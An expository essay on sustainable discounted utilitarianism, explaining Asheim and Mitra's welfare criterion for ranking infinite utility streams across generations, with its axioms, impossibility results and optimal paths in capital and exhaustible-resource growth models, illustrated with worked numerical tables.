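# Sustainable discounted utilitarianism and related criteria that protect worse-off future generations

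## How discounted utilitarianism treats later generations

Sustainable discounted utilitarianism (SDU) is a rule in welfare economics for ranking possible futures by how well off each successive generation would be. The economists Geir Asheim and Tapan Mitra proposed it in 2010 as an amendment to discounted utilitarianism (DU), the method economists most often use to compare people living at different dates. DU adds up wellbeing over time and gives each generation a smaller weight than the one before it. SDU keeps these shrinking weights when the present is worse off than the future, but gives the present no weight when it is better off. A few related criteria also protect worse-off generations, by other means.

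All of them respond to things that DU gets wrong, and to the fact that the obvious alternatives go wrong too.

### The discounted sum

A generation's utility is a number for how well off its members are. These numbers have to be comparable, so that a rise from 5 to 6 is as large a gain for one generation as for any other. This is a strong assumption, but Manski (2025) notes in *What is the general Welfare?* that economists have commonly made it and added the utilities together. A utility stream is an infinite list of the levels in order, u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on, starting with the generation now alive. Three dots after a number mean that it repeats forever, so (12, 2, 2, ...) describes one generation at 12 and all later ones at 2. Population is constant throughout.

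DU gives a stream the value

W = (1 − δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + ...)

where δ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The bracket alone would already rank streams correctly. The (1 − δ) in front makes the weights add up to 1, and so a stream with every generation at 10 has a value of exactly 10. This puts the value of a whole stream on the same scale as the utility of a single generation, which makes it possible to ask whether the present is better or worse off than "the future" taken as one thing. The formula also splits in two: W equals (1 − δ) times the present generation's utility, plus δ times the value of the stream that starts with the next generation.

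With δ = 0.6 the weights fall like this:

| Generation | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 (the present) | 0.4000 |
| 1 | 0.2400 |
| 2 | 0.1440 |
| 3 | 0.0864 |
| 4 | 0.0518 |
| 5 | 0.0311 |
| 6 | 0.0187 |
| 7 | 0.0112 |
| 8 | 0.0067 |
| 9 | 0.0040 |
| All later generations together | 0.0060 |

The tenth generation in the list counts for one hundredth as much as the present one, and the infinitely many generations after it together count for about 0.6 per cent of the total weight. Economists often express δ as a utility discount rate ρ, with δ = 1/(1 + ρ). A factor of 0.6 means a rate of about 67 per cent per generation, which is not absurdly harsh, since it equals only 1.7 per cent a year if a generation lasts thirty years.

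In one stream, every generation has 10. In another, the first five generations have 12 and all later generations have 2. DU values the first stream at 10 and the second at about 11.2, so it ranks the second higher. Compared with the first stream, five generations gain 2 each and infinitely many lose 8 each, but DU discounts the later losses so heavily that they add up to less than the early gains.

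### Discounting utility and discounting consumption

Much confusion about discounting comes from treating the discount rate for money and the discount rate for utility as the same. *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (Ramsey 1928), which founded the theory of optimal saving, distinguished them. Someone who can lend at an interest rate r must be indifferent between a pound now and (1 + r) pounds in a year, but their discount rate for utility may be quite different. This is because a pound buys less utility for a rich person than for a poor one, so the value of an extra pound changes as consumption changes, even for someone who cares equally about all dates.

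Ramsey's equations say that along the best path, the utility from an extra pound falls each year at the rate r − ρ. Suppose that this marginal utility drops by η per cent whenever consumption rises by 1 per cent, and that consumption grows at the rate g. Marginal utility then falls at the rate ηg, and setting the two expressions equal gives what economists now call the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the consumption discount rate, the rate to use in a cost-benefit analysis done in money. With ρ at 1 per cent, η at 2 and growth of 2 per cent, r is 5 per cent, and only 1 point of that comes from caring less about the future. If consumption instead shrinks by 1 per cent a year, r is minus 1 per cent. A unit of consumption is then worth more later than now, even though ρ is still positive, because the people who receive it will be poorer.

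The ethical dispute is about the utility discount rate, ρ, so objecting to discounting utility does not imply objecting to discounting money in a growing economy. Asheim and Buchholz (2000) make this point about their own defence of a zero utility discount rate in *The Malleability of Undiscounted Utilitarianism as a Criterion of Intergenerational Justice*, partly with climate policy in mind.

### The objection to a positive rate

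Ramsey set ρ to zero for most of his article. He wrote that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". The economist Arthur Pigou had taken a similar view in 1920. According to *The Ramsey Exercise* on the HET Website, a site on the history of economic thought, Pigou held that time preference is a personal weakness and has no place in judging what is good for society. Asheim and Buchholz appeal to equal treatment. They argue that if population is constant and nothing is uncertain, generations differ only in when they appear, and nobody would accept such a difference as a reason to count one living person for less than another.

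Ramsey himself was not consistent about this, or so it can seem. In an earlier after-dinner talk to the Apostles, a private Cambridge society, he remarked that the eventual cooling of the world is so far off that its present value, at compound discount, is almost nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) offer an explanation from the economist Ken-Ichi Akao, that Ramsey was describing his own personal rate to his friends and a public rate to the readers of the *Economic Journal*. That seems right, and it fits Pigou's distinction well. (A chance that later generations never exist is a separate reason to discount, and Ramsey's model leaves it out.)

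Even when Ramsey allowed a positive discount rate, his example was only about ¾ per cent a year. At that rate, utility now is worth twice as much as utility a century later and four times as much as utility two centuries later.

### Capital and an exhaustible resource

Even a small discount rate can do large damage to later generations. The standard demonstration uses a model that Partha Dasgupta, Geoffrey Heal and Robert Solow developed in 1974, in which an economy makes its output from labour, capital (machines, buildings) and a fixed stock of a resource such as oil. Without some of the resource, output is zero. The question is whether people can maintain their standard of living for ever by building machines as the oil runs down.

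Later generations can consume as much as earlier ones despite a finite resource stock if capital is a good enough substitute for the resource. Suppose output is Q = kᵃxᵇ, where k is capital, x is the amount of resource extracted that year, and the labour force is fixed. Each year people invest the share b of output, consume the rest, and extract just enough to hold output constant. Capital then grows by bQ every year, and the extraction needed is proportional to k raised to the power −a/b. If a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, doubling the capital stock cuts the required extraction to an eighth. When a exceeds b, total extraction over all time is finite, so the existing stock can support some constant positive level of output. Otherwise, the total is infinite and no constant positive level of consumption can last.

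However, the return on capital falls over time, because an extra machine adds less and less to output when there are many machines and very little oil to run them. In this example the return is aQ/k. If capital starts at three years' worth of output, the return starts at 10 per cent a year. On the constant path, it falls to 1 per cent after 270 years and continues towards zero.

Solved for consumption growth, the Ramsey rule is g = (r − ρ)/η. Under DU, consumption therefore grows while the return on capital is above ρ and shrinks once the return is below it. Asheim and Buchholz note that the return goes to zero along every efficient path on which consumption never falls. The return on such a path eventually drops below any positive ρ, so DU cannot select it. Instead, DU selects a path on which consumption approaches zero, even though the economy could have supported every generation at a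 constant, positive level. A lower ρ delays the decline but does not prevent it.

DU looks much better in the simpler economy Ramsey used, which has capital but no exhaustible resource. There the return on capital falls only because people accumulate more of it. If the return starts above ρ, people under DU accumulate capital until the return falls to ρ, and consumption rises and then levels off. Asheim and Buchholz therefore borrow the phrase "fair weather criterion" to describe DU. It gives decent results only when conditions favor later generations, which is a poor property in a rule meant to settle conflicts between generations.

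### What goes wrong without discounting

If ρ is the problem, the natural response is to set it to zero and add up utilities with equal weights. One difficulty is that the sum over infinitely many generations is usually infinite. Ramsey avoided this by minimizing the sum of each year's shortfall from bliss, his term for the best attainable level of enjoyment. The later catching-up criterion is based on how the running totals of two utility streams compare up to some date, as that date moves further into the future.

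The other difficulty is ethical, as Ramsey's own example shows. His rule says that the amount saved, times the marginal utility of consumption, should equal the gap between bliss and present utility. He imagined a family with an income of £500 a year, and put utility at 8 for bliss and 3 for spending £200, a gap of 5. An extra pound of spending at that level adds about one sixtieth of a unit of utility, so the family should save the other £300, since 300 × 1/60 = 5. Ramsey admitted that this is far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

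Later models gave similar figures. Asheim and Buchholz cite calculations by James Mirrlees and Sukhamoy Chakravarty in which the present generation has to save around half of national income. The philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarianism may impose heavy sacrifices on poorer generations for the benefit of far richer later ones, and reluctantly conceded that discounting corrects this to some extent. Kenneth Arrow similarly held that treating generations equally is reasonable in itself but conflicts with a very strong intuition that no generation should have to save that much. This is the main ethical defence of a positive ρ. It uses the discount rate to limit what a poor present generation owes to richer later ones, without claiming that later people matter less.

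Asheim and Buchholz reply that changing the utility function can have the same effect as discounting. They illustrate this with an economy of two generations that starts with 2 units of goods, where every unit the first generation saves becomes 4 units for the second. Suppose the utility of consumption is its square root. Without discounting, the sum of utilities is largest when the first generation consumes 0.4 and the second 6.4, which is the kind of outcome Rawls disliked. A discount factor of ½ changes these amounts to 1 and 4, but so does using the logarithm of consumption instead of the square root, with no discounting. The logarithm flattens out faster as consumption rises, so making a rich generation richer adds less to the sum. They also prove that in several standard types of economy, including the one with an exhaustible resource, any efficient path on which consumption never falls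 is the unique best path under undiscounted utilitarianism for some choice of utility function.

This only half succeeds as a defence of undiscounted utilitarianism, as Asheim and Buchholz acknowledge. If we can justify any such path by choosing a suitable utility function, the theory gives no advice until someone fixes the function, and it is hard to see what general principle would fix it. The reply also does not help someone who takes the utility numbers as settled. For that person, a gain of 5.1 to a generation at 100 still justifies a loss of 5 to a generation at 6.

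Maximin avoids such bargains altogether. It ranks streams by the utility of the worst-off generation and ignores everything else. Leximin refines it: where the worst-off are equally well off in both streams, it compares the next worst-off, and so on upwards. Rawls's work made the idea famous, though he did not apply it to saving. In the two-generation economy both rules give 1.6 to each generation:

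| Rule | First generation consumes | Second generation consumes |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted, square-root utility | 0.4 | 6.4 |
| Discount factor ½, square-root utility | 1 | 4 |
| Undiscounted, logarithmic utility | 1 | 4 |
| Maximin or leximin | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Maximin and leximin can keep a poor society poor. Suppose every generation has 2, and the present generation could go down to 1.9 to raise all later generations to 10. Both criteria reject this sacrifice because it would make the present generation the worst off, and no benefit to others can make up for that. The next generation faces the same choice, and both criteria reject the sacrifice again for the same reason. DU with δ = 0.6 favors the sacrifice, valuing the stream at 6.76 with it and 2 without it.

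### Equal treatment and the limits of a formula

To find out whether a better rule exists, economists have started from the properties it should have. Two seem hard to reject. Under Finite Anonymity, swapping the utilities of finitely many generations leaves a stream equally good. Under Strong Pareto, a stream becomes better if at least one generation gains and none loses.

DU satisfies Strong Pareto because it gives every generation positive weight, but it violates Finite Anonymity. With δ = 0.6, the stream (10, 5, 5, ...) has a value of 7, and swapping the first two generations to get (5, 10, 5, 5, ...) lowers it to 6.2. Maximin satisfies Finite Anonymity because it ignores dates, but it violates Strong Pareto. It treats (2, 2, 2, ...) and (2, 10, 10, ...) as equally good, although every generation after the first is far better off in the second stream.

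Asheim and Buchholz conclude from the two axioms that no path on which consumption ever falls can be best if capital is productive, so that goods set aside now become more goods later. If one generation were better off than the next, the two could exchange consumption levels with something left over. The exchange itself is neutral by Finite Anonymity, and the leftover makes it an improvement by Strong Pareto. This result makes the complaint about DU and the exhaustible resource precise, and it depends on nothing more controversial than the two axioms.

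In 2003 Tapan Mitra, who later worked on SDU, and Kaushik Basu proved that no function that assigns a real number to every infinite utility stream satisfies both Finite Anonymity and Strong Pareto. The proof is short and needs only two utility levels, 0 and 1.

Suppose such a function W exists. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order and assign one to each generation. For any real number z between 0 and 1, build a stream in which a generation has utility 1 if its fraction is below z, and 0 otherwise. Then raise one generation in that stream from 0 to 1. By Strong Pareto this increases W, so the values of W before and after the change are the endpoints of an interval. For a larger number z′, the stream has a 1 wherever the stream for z has one, and infinitely many more. The z′ stream is better than even the raised z stream, because we can swap the raised generation, if necessary,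 with one of those extra places, which leaves W unchanged by Finite Anonymity, and the z′ stream still has more 1s. The interval for z′ therefore lies wholly above the interval for z. Since every interval contains a fraction and no two intervals overlap, each real number between 0 and 1 would have a different fraction matched to it. This is impossible, because all the fractions can be put in a list and all the real numbers cannot, so W cannot exist.

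Complete rankings that satisfy both of the theorem's axioms do exist, by a result of Lars-Gunnar Svensson that Asheim and Buchholz rely on, but the proof gives no way of writing one down, so it is little use to someone comparing two climate policies. Weakening the axioms slightly does not help much either. Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2009), in *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams*, weakened the Pareto condition so that gains to just a few generations need not count as an improvement, and still found no function compatible with equal treatment. Alcantud, in *The impossibility of social evaluations of infinite streams with strict inequality aversion*, found that numerical functions are almost always incompatible with axioms that count a reduction in inequality as a strict improvement.

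Anyone who wants a formula must therefore give something up. DU gives up equal treatment in every case, even when the later generation is poorer. Asheim and Mitra wanted a replacement that could still assign a number to each stream while meeting two conditions. When the present is better off than the future, the future's interests should have priority, so that no generation lives well by running down what a poorer successor will need. When the present is worse off, its losses should still be weighed against later generations' gains, so that a poor generation has reason to invest in growth without having to give up most of its income.

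## The axioms behind the rule and what they cost

No numerical formula can satisfy both Finite Anonymity and Strong Pareto, so economists who want a formula have looked for weaker ways to express fairness between generations. Dubey and Laguzzi (2021), in *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams*, divide equity conditions into two groups. Procedural conditions, such as Finite Anonymity, require a ranking to ignore any change that leaves the overall distribution of utilities unchanged. Consequentialist conditions require it to favor, or at least not penalize, certain changes that make the distribution more equal. SDU rests on a consequentialist condition called Hammond Equity for the Future (HEF).

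HEF applies when the present generation is better off than all later ones, who share a common level of utility. Suppose the present generation gives up some utility, all later generations rise to the same higher level, and the present generation is still better off than they are. HEF then requires the new stream to be at least as good as the original. In symbols, if x₀ > y₀ > y > x, then (y₀, y, y, ...) must be at least as good as (x₀, x, x, ...). Only the order of the four levels matters, so HEF holds however much the present generation loses and however little the later ones gain.

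For example, the present might go from 10 to 8 so that all later generations rise from 4 to 4.5:

| Stream | DU, δ = 0.6 | SDU, δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 4, 4, ...) | 6.4 | 4 |
| (8, 4.5, 4.5, ...) | 5.9 | 4.5 |

DU ranks the first stream higher, which violates HEF. Under SDU, the value of a stream depends on future welfare, which is the SDU value of the stream that starts with the next generation. If present utility is below future welfare, the whole stream has the value (1 − δ) × (present utility) + δ × (future welfare). Otherwise, its value equals future welfare. If a stream eventually becomes constant, future welfare from then on is the constant level, and we can work backwards from there to the present. The present is better off in both streams here, so their SDU values are 4 and 4.5. DU still conflicts with HEF when δ is closer to 1. Even at δ = 0.99, DU ranks the same sacrifice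 of 2 as worse than no sacrifice if each later generation gains only 0.02.

### Why egalitarians and utilitarians can accept HEF

Asheim and Mitra (2008), in *Sustainability and discounted utilitarianism in models of economic growth*, argue that people can endorse HEF from an egalitarian or a utilitarian point of view, because several older and stronger conditions imply it. Each argument also assumes monotonicity, meaning that raising some generations' utility without lowering any other's never makes a stream worse.

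Hammond Equity, which Peter Hammond introduced in 1976, applies when two people's interests conflict and everyone else's position stays the same. If one of the two is worse off than the other under both options, the option that person prefers is at least as good. Moving from (10, 4, 4, ...) to (8, 4.5, 4, 4, ...) takes 2 from the present generation and gives 0.5 to the next, which is poorer in both streams, so the change makes things no worse. By monotonicity, raising every later generation from 4 to 4.5 makes things no worse either. The resulting stream, (8, 4.5, 4.5, ...), is therefore at least as good as the original, as HEF requires.

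The Pigou–Dalton principle supports a transfer only if one person's gain equals the other's loss and the giver does not end up poorer than the receiver. Together with monotonicity, it can still support a sacrifice of 2 for gains of 0.5, because there are many later generations. The present can transfer 0.5 to each of the next four, which gives (8, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4, 4, ...), and monotonicity again covers the gains of the remaining generations.

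Lorenz domination, a standard test in the study of inequality, compares two distributions with the same total by adding up utilities from the worst off upwards. A distribution is better if its running total is never lower and is higher somewhere. The first five generations have a total of 26 in both streams:

| Number of worst-off generations counted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
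| 10, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 26 |
| 8, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 13.5 | 18 | 26 |

Utilitarians who do not discount can reach the same verdict without any of this, because the gains of four generations offset the present generation's loss and any later gains are a net improvement.

I think the utilitarian support is more fragile than this example suggests.

The utilitarian case for a sacrifice depends on how many later generations there are. Suppose the present falls from 1,000 to 4.1 so that every later generation can rise from 4 to 4.001. HEF also supports this sacrifice, but it takes 995,900 generations, or about 30 million years at thirty years each, for the gains to equal the present's loss. If the generations never end, the gains eventually exceed the loss. Someone who expects humanity to end before the gains match the loss has no utilitarian reason to accept the sacrifice,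 and Pigou–Dalton transfers cannot justify it either. Hammond Equity can, because it ignores the size of gains and losses, which is also why people find it extreme. Dubey and Laguzzi note that Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, who proposed a strict version in 1977, called it an "extremist equity axiom".

### Six conditions and the rules that meet them

Asheim and Mitra work in the framework of the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1960 derived DU from conditions on how to rank streams. They verify that SDU meets six conditions. In a companion paper with Bertil Tungodden, they had already proved that a rule meets all six exactly when it belongs to a wider class, the sustainable recursive welfare functions.

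| Condition | Requirement | A rule that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The ranking covers every pair of streams and is consistent: if A is at least as good as B and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Catching-up, since two running totals can keep overtaking each other |
| Monotonicity | Gains that cost nobody anything never make a stream worse | Ranking streams only by how equal they are |
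| Restricted Continuity | If a series of streams gets ever closer to one with a constant level after the present, and all of them are at least as good as some stream B, then so is the one they approach (likewise for "at most as good") | Leximin |
| Independent Future | If the present has the same utility in two streams, they rank in the same order as their futures do | Maximin |
| Restricted Dominance | If everyone has the same utility, lowering the present's alone makes the stream worse | Looking only at the lowest level in the distant future |
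| HEF | A better-off present's sacrifice for a uniform later gain makes nothing worse, if the present stays better off | DU |

DU meets the other five. Independent Future ensures that the next generation, applying the same rule to what remains, will rank the options as the present one did and so has no reason to abandon the plan. Maximin violates this axiom because it treats (1, 4, 4, ...) and (1, 2, 2, ...) as equally good, even though the next generation would rank 4 forever above 2 forever.

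Together with monotonicity, HEF and continuity imply that the present generation's utility makes no difference to the ranking once that generation is at least as well off as the future. By HEF, (8, 4, 4, ...) is at least as good as (10, 3.9, 3.9, ...), (10, 3.99, 3.99, ...), and so on, however close the later level gets to 4. By continuity, it is then at least as good as (10, 4, 4, ...). Monotonicity gives the opposite comparison, so the two streams are equally good. The same argument works with any number between 4 and 10 in place of 8, and by continuity with 4 as well. The result also holds when later generations differ from one another, because Independent Future lets us replace their stream with an equally good constant one.

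The general form of the rules follows from this. By Independent Future, the value of a stream depends only on present utility and future welfare. When present utility is at or above future welfare, the value equals future welfare. When present utility is below future welfare, Restricted Dominance makes the value lower than future welfare, but the conditions do not determine how much lower. A rule whose discount factor rose smoothly as the future became richer would also satisfy the conditions.

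SDU fills this gap with DU's constant discount factor. Asheim and Mitra give no separate axioms for this choice, and describe SDU as a small modification of DU, adopted for tractability. Adding the requirement that the rule agree with DU on non-decreasing streams, in which no generation is worse off than the one before it, would be enough to single out SDU. For example, at δ = 0.6, DU makes (2, 10, 10, ...) as good as 6.8 for every generation. A rule in the class that agrees with this must assign 6.8 whenever the present has 2 and future welfare is 10, and similar streams determine the value for every other combination.

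HEF and continuity justify giving no weight to a better-off present, but the six conditions don't justify discounting a better-off future at a constant rate. To justify that, a defender of SDU has to appeal to the concern of Rawls and Arrow that a poor generation should not have to save too much for richer ones. The definition of SDU also doesn't fix a unique value unless utilities stay within some limit. Asheim and Mitra give an example with δ = ½ in which two functions meet their definition, but one assigns 0 and the other 1 to the stream (1, 0, 2, 0, 4, 0, 8, 0, ...).

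Every rule in the class also meets two conditions that Graciela Chichilnisky proposed in 1996 for judging sustainable development. They exclude a dictatorship of the present, in which changes after some date can never reverse a strict ranking, and a dictatorship of the future, in which changes to finitely many generations can never reverse one.

Suppose that utilities must lie between 0 and 10, and compare 10 for everyone with 5 for everyone. Under DU with δ = 0.6, the first ten generations determine the ranking. Even if everyone after them gets 0 in the better stream and 10 in the worse one, the better stream still has the higher value, 9.94 versus 5.03. Under SDU, a permanent drop to 0, however distant, reduces the better stream's value to 0. SDU is also sensitive to the present. It gives (5, 5, 5, ...) a value of 5 and (2, 5, 5, ...) a value of 3.8, but lowering only the present generation's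 utility in the first of these to 1 reduces its value to 3.4 and reverses the ranking.

### Giving up Independent Present

SDU violates Independent Present, one of Koopmans's conditions for DU. Under this condition, if two streams differ only in their first two generations, their ranking must not depend on the utilities of later generations, which are the same in both streams.

Suppose the first two generations can have either 1 and 4 or 2 and 2. Everyone after them has 5 in one case and 2 in the other:

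| Stream | DU, δ = 0.6 | SDU, δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 4, 5, 5, ...) | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| (2, 2, 5, 5, ...) | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| (1, 4, 2, 2, ...) | 2.08 | 1.6 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2, ...) | 2 | 2 |

DU favors 1 and 4 in both cases. SDU agrees when later generations have 5, but not when they have 2. In the first case, the present generation's sacrifice helps the next generation, which is also poorer than all later ones. In the second, every generation could have had 2, and the sacrifice makes the present generation the poorest so that just one generation can have 4. It seems reasonable to judge these cases differently, but a rule that satisfies Independent Present cannot do so.

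Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden also could not have kept Independent Present alongside their six conditions. If a present generation that is better off than the future gets no weight, then (5, 2, 2, ...) is as good as (2, 2, 2, ...). Put a generation with 2 in front of each, and by Independent Future (2, 5, 2, 2, ...) is as good as (2, 2, 2, 2, ...). Independent Present would let us change the 2s to 5s from the third generation on in both streams, making (2, 5, 5, 5, ...) as good as (2, 2, 5, 5, ...). Removing the common first generation then makes (5, 5, 5, ...) as good as (2, 5, 5, ...), which Restricted Dominance rules out.

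Giving up Independent Present makes SDU harder to apply than DU. Under DU, someone comparing two policies that affect only the next two generations can ignore everything later. Under SDU, they need an estimate of how well off later generations will be, even though neither policy will change it. Analysts need such estimates anyway for decisions with effects over centuries, but for shorter-term decisions they are an added burden.

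### A free gain that counts for nothing

Suppose a new drug makes everyone alive today happier and doesn't affect later generations. If the present is already better off than the future, SDU gives the drug no value. The streams (10, 4, 4, ...), (8, 4, 4, ...) and (4, 4, 4, ...) all have a value of 4, so SDU violates Strong Pareto.

SDU also violates a much weaker condition, Weak Pareto, which Dubey and Laguzzi define as requiring a stream to be better if every generation gains. For example, every generation is better off in a stream of 5, 4.5, 4.33, 4.25 and so on, which approaches 4 but stays above it, than in a stream with 4 for everyone. But SDU gives both streams a value of 4, because each generation's utility in the first stream is above future welfare, so its gain doesn't count. SDU does rank a stream higher if every generation gains by at least some fixed amount, however small.

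Asheim and Mitra's results suggest a reply to the objection for economies that can save. A rich present generation that receives a windfall can invest it, and the gain to later generations then counts. In both of the growth models they study, the best stream under SDU is efficient, meaning that no generation could be made better off without making another worse off. This reply works well when the task is to find the best path for a productive economy, but it does not help when someone has to rank a fixed list of policies or when the gain, like a cured illness, cannot be passed on.

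Another reply is to drop continuity, which the argument above relied on heavily. Whether this is enough depends on what else is required of the ranking. Asheim and Tungodden found that HEF, though weaker than other consequentialist conditions, still conflicts with Strong Pareto under further requirements on the ranking.

If the ranking must be a numerical function, a short proof based on the same idea as Basu and Mitra's theorem shows the conflict. For each level z between 4 and 5, Strong Pareto gives (10, z, z, ...) a higher value than (8, z, z, ...), so the two values are the endpoints of an interval. For a larger level z′, HEF makes (8, z′, z′, ...) at least as good as (10, z, z, ...), so the interval for z′ lies above the interval for z. There would then be a separate interval for every real number between 4 and 5, which the proof of that theorem showed to be impossible. Neither this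 argument nor Alcantud's impossibility result requires continuity.

Giving up both continuity and the single number does solve the problem. For example, we can rank streams by SDU and use DU to break ties. Making someone better off and nobody worse off never lowers the SDU value and always raises the DU value, so this ranking satisfies Strong Pareto. It also satisfies HEF, because SDU already decides every case to which HEF applies. However, the ranking can change abruptly. The stream (10, 4, 4, ...) ranks above (8, 4, 4, ...), but falls below it if its later generations have even slightly less than 4, such as 3.999. A small measurement error could therefore reverse the ranking, although the same is true of any rule when two options are nearly tied.

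Tie-breaking gives some value to a present gain that harms no later generation, but it doesn't change how SDU weighs present gains against future losses. If the drug raises the present generation from 10 to 100 and lowers each later generation by 0.001, SDU still rejects it when later generations are at about 4. HEF rules out counting the drug as an improvement, with or without continuity. A defender can point out that infinitely many people lose, and that all of them are worse off than the people who gain. Anyone who still finds the verdict unacceptable has to reject HEF, and with it the main reason for choosing SDU over DU.

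### Unequal treatment that remains

SDU also violates Finite Anonymity, and it can favor a richer earlier generation over a poorer later one. This happens when both are poorer than the future after them:

| Stream | SDU, δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|
| (4, 2, 10, 10, ...) | 5.68 |
| (3, 3, 10, 10, ...) | 5.52 |
| (2, 4, 10, 10, ...) | 5.36 |

In the first stream, the present generation has twice as much as the next one. But future welfare is 6.8 because of the 10s that follow, so SDU treats the present as worse off than the future and discounts the next generation as DU would. A transfer that leaves each of the two generations with 3 lowers the value of the stream, and so does swapping their positions. HEF does not apply here because the later generations are not all at the same level.

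SDU therefore violates Hammond Equity and the Pigou–Dalton principle, even though both imply HEF. An egalitarian who accepted HEF because of either principle has good reason to be dissatisfied with SDU. SDU protects the future as a whole, which does little for a poor generation followed by rich ones.

Asheim and Mitra defend giving up Finite Anonymity by pointing to the results of two rules that satisfy it. In the economy with an exhaustible resource, undiscounted utilitarianism leads to unlimited growth and unbounded inequality, while leximin can leave a poor society poor. These are fair criticisms of the two rules, but they don't show that equal treatment always has such results. Rank-discounted utilitarianism satisfies Finite Anonymity because it discounts according to how well off a generation is instead of when it lives.

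Complete rankings can also combine far more equity with full sensitivity to gains. *Ordering infinite utility streams* (Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura, 2007) characterises rankings that satisfy Strong Pareto, Finite Anonymity and a strict Pigou–Dalton transfer principle. These rankings also satisfy HEF, by the argument from transfers, but Basu and Mitra's theorem implies that no numerical function can represent any of them.

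According to Dubey and Laguzzi's survey, no numerical function can satisfy both Hammond Equity and Strong Pareto if there are four or more possible levels of utility. Replacing Strong Pareto with Weak Pareto makes such a function possible only if every set of possible levels has a lowest member. This is true of the whole numbers from 0 upwards, but not of all the real numbers between 0 and 1.

Dubey and Laguzzi study a condition that favors reducing inequality between infinitely many pairs of generations at once, for instance by moving every pair from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.1). They prove that a numerical function can satisfy both this condition and monotonicity only if there are at most five utility levels. SDU can handle a continuous range of levels because HEF is a much weaker condition, applying only when one generation makes a sacrifice and all the others share the same level.

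## What the rule recommends in models of growth and resource use

The axioms rank streams whether or not an economy could produce them. To find out what SDU recommends in practice, Asheim and Mitra worked out the best attainable stream in the two economies where DU had performed differently, Ramsey's and the one with an exhaustible resource. They claim that SDU combines development with equity in both economies, because poor societies grow and rich ones do not live at their descendants' expense.

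The numerical examples use the logarithm of consumption as utility.

### Growth with capital alone

In Ramsey's economy, each generation inherits a capital stock k and produces net output f(k), which it divides between consumption and new capital. It can also consume some of the capital. The return on capital falls as the stock grows, and technology never changes.

Suppose every generation keeps capital intact and consumes f(k). The present generation could save one more unit. If its successors maintain the extra capital, each of them gains f′(k), the return on the last unit of capital, forever. Everyone starts at the same level, so a small change in consumption is worth the same utility to each generation. SDU gives the present's loss a weight of 1 − δ and the permanent gain a weight of δ, which makes the saving worthwhile if

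δf′(k) > 1 − δ, or equivalently δ(1 + f′(k)) > 1

In other words, the return on capital has to exceed the utility discount rate ρ. If the present generation instead consumes some of its capital, it becomes better off than the future, so SDU counts only the later loss. SDU therefore never recommends this, whatever the return.

Asheim and Mitra prove that the same test determines the whole path. If the initial return exceeds ρ, the SDU optimum is the growing path that DU recommends. Otherwise, the optimum is to keep consumption constant at f(k). Asheim (2016), in *Sustainable growth*, expresses the threshold as the smallest capital stock at which δ(1 + f′(k)) is no greater than 1.

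The result for poor economies has a short proof. At each step SDU takes DU's weighted average or future welfare, whichever is lower, so the SDU value of a stream is never above its DU value. The two values are equal if consumption never falls. When DU's best path is a growing one, every other path has a lower DU value and an SDU value no higher than that, so the growing path is also best under SDU.

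Take f(k) = 4√k and δ = 0.6. The return is 2/√k per generation, which equals ρ, or two thirds, when capital is 9 and output is 12. One economy starts below this threshold and one above it:

| | Initial capital 1, output 4 | Initial capital 36, output 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial return per generation | 200% (3.7% a year) | 33% (1% a year) |
| Consumption under DU | 3.1, 4.5, 5.9, 7.0, ... rising towards 12 | 32, 27, 23, 20, ... falling towards 12 |
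| Consumption under SDU | The same | 24 for every generation |

The poor economy could have had 4 forever. Its first generation gives up a little under a quarter of that, and the second is already better off than it would have been without growth. In the rich economy, two generations are better off under DU than under SDU, and all the others are worse off. A different utility function would change the speed of growth or decline but not the threshold, which depends only on δ and the return on capital.

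SDU and DU therefore disagree in this model only when the return on capital is below ρ. With ρ at 1 per cent a year and a return of 4 per cent, they recommend the same path, so replacing DU with SDU would not change the recommended saving.

### Growth with an exhaustible resource

The resource model is harder because the return on capital keeps falling even if consumption is constant. A high return today is weak evidence of how much an investment can benefit people in the distant future, so the theorem uses two discount factors.

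Suppose consumption is constant along an efficient path, and let pₜ be the amount the present generation would have to give up to provide one extra unit to generation t. The short-run discount factor is p₁, which is low when the current return on capital is high. The long-run discount factor is P/(1 + P), where P = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + ... is the amount the present generation would have to give up to provide every later generation with one extra unit. Under SDU, this permanent gain is worth the sacrifice if δ > (1 − δ)P, or equivalently if the long-run factor is below δ.

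With Ramsey's technology, the short-run and long-run factors are equal when capital is constant. With an exhaustible resource, the long-run factor is higher. In the earlier example with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the return starts at 10 per cent a year, so the short-run factor is about 0.91. Because the return then falls, a permanent extra unit of consumption each year requires giving up 15 units now, instead of the 10 it would require at a constant return. This is equivalent to a long-run return of about 6.7 per cent, or a long-run factor of about 0.94.

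Asheim and Mitra prove that if the long-run factor starts at or above δ, the SDU optimum is constant consumption. If it starts below δ, consumption rises for a finite number of generations and then stays constant. In both cases, the optimal path maximizes DU among all feasible paths on which consumption never falls.

In the example, the long-run return is always two thirds of the short-run return, because their ratio is (a − b)/a. If ρ is 1 per cent a year, growth stops when capital equals 20 years' worth of the output the economy can then sustain. At that point an extra unit of capital still earns 1.5 per cent a year, which is enough for DU to recommend more saving. SDU does not, because the return will keep falling and so the extra unit cannot sustain a permanent gain of 1.5 per cent a year.

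### When consumption falls under SDU

In both models, the return on capital never rises while consumption is constant, so no generation has a better opportunity to invest than the one before it. Asheim and Mitra show that SDU can recommend a fall in consumption if capital is unusually productive in one period.

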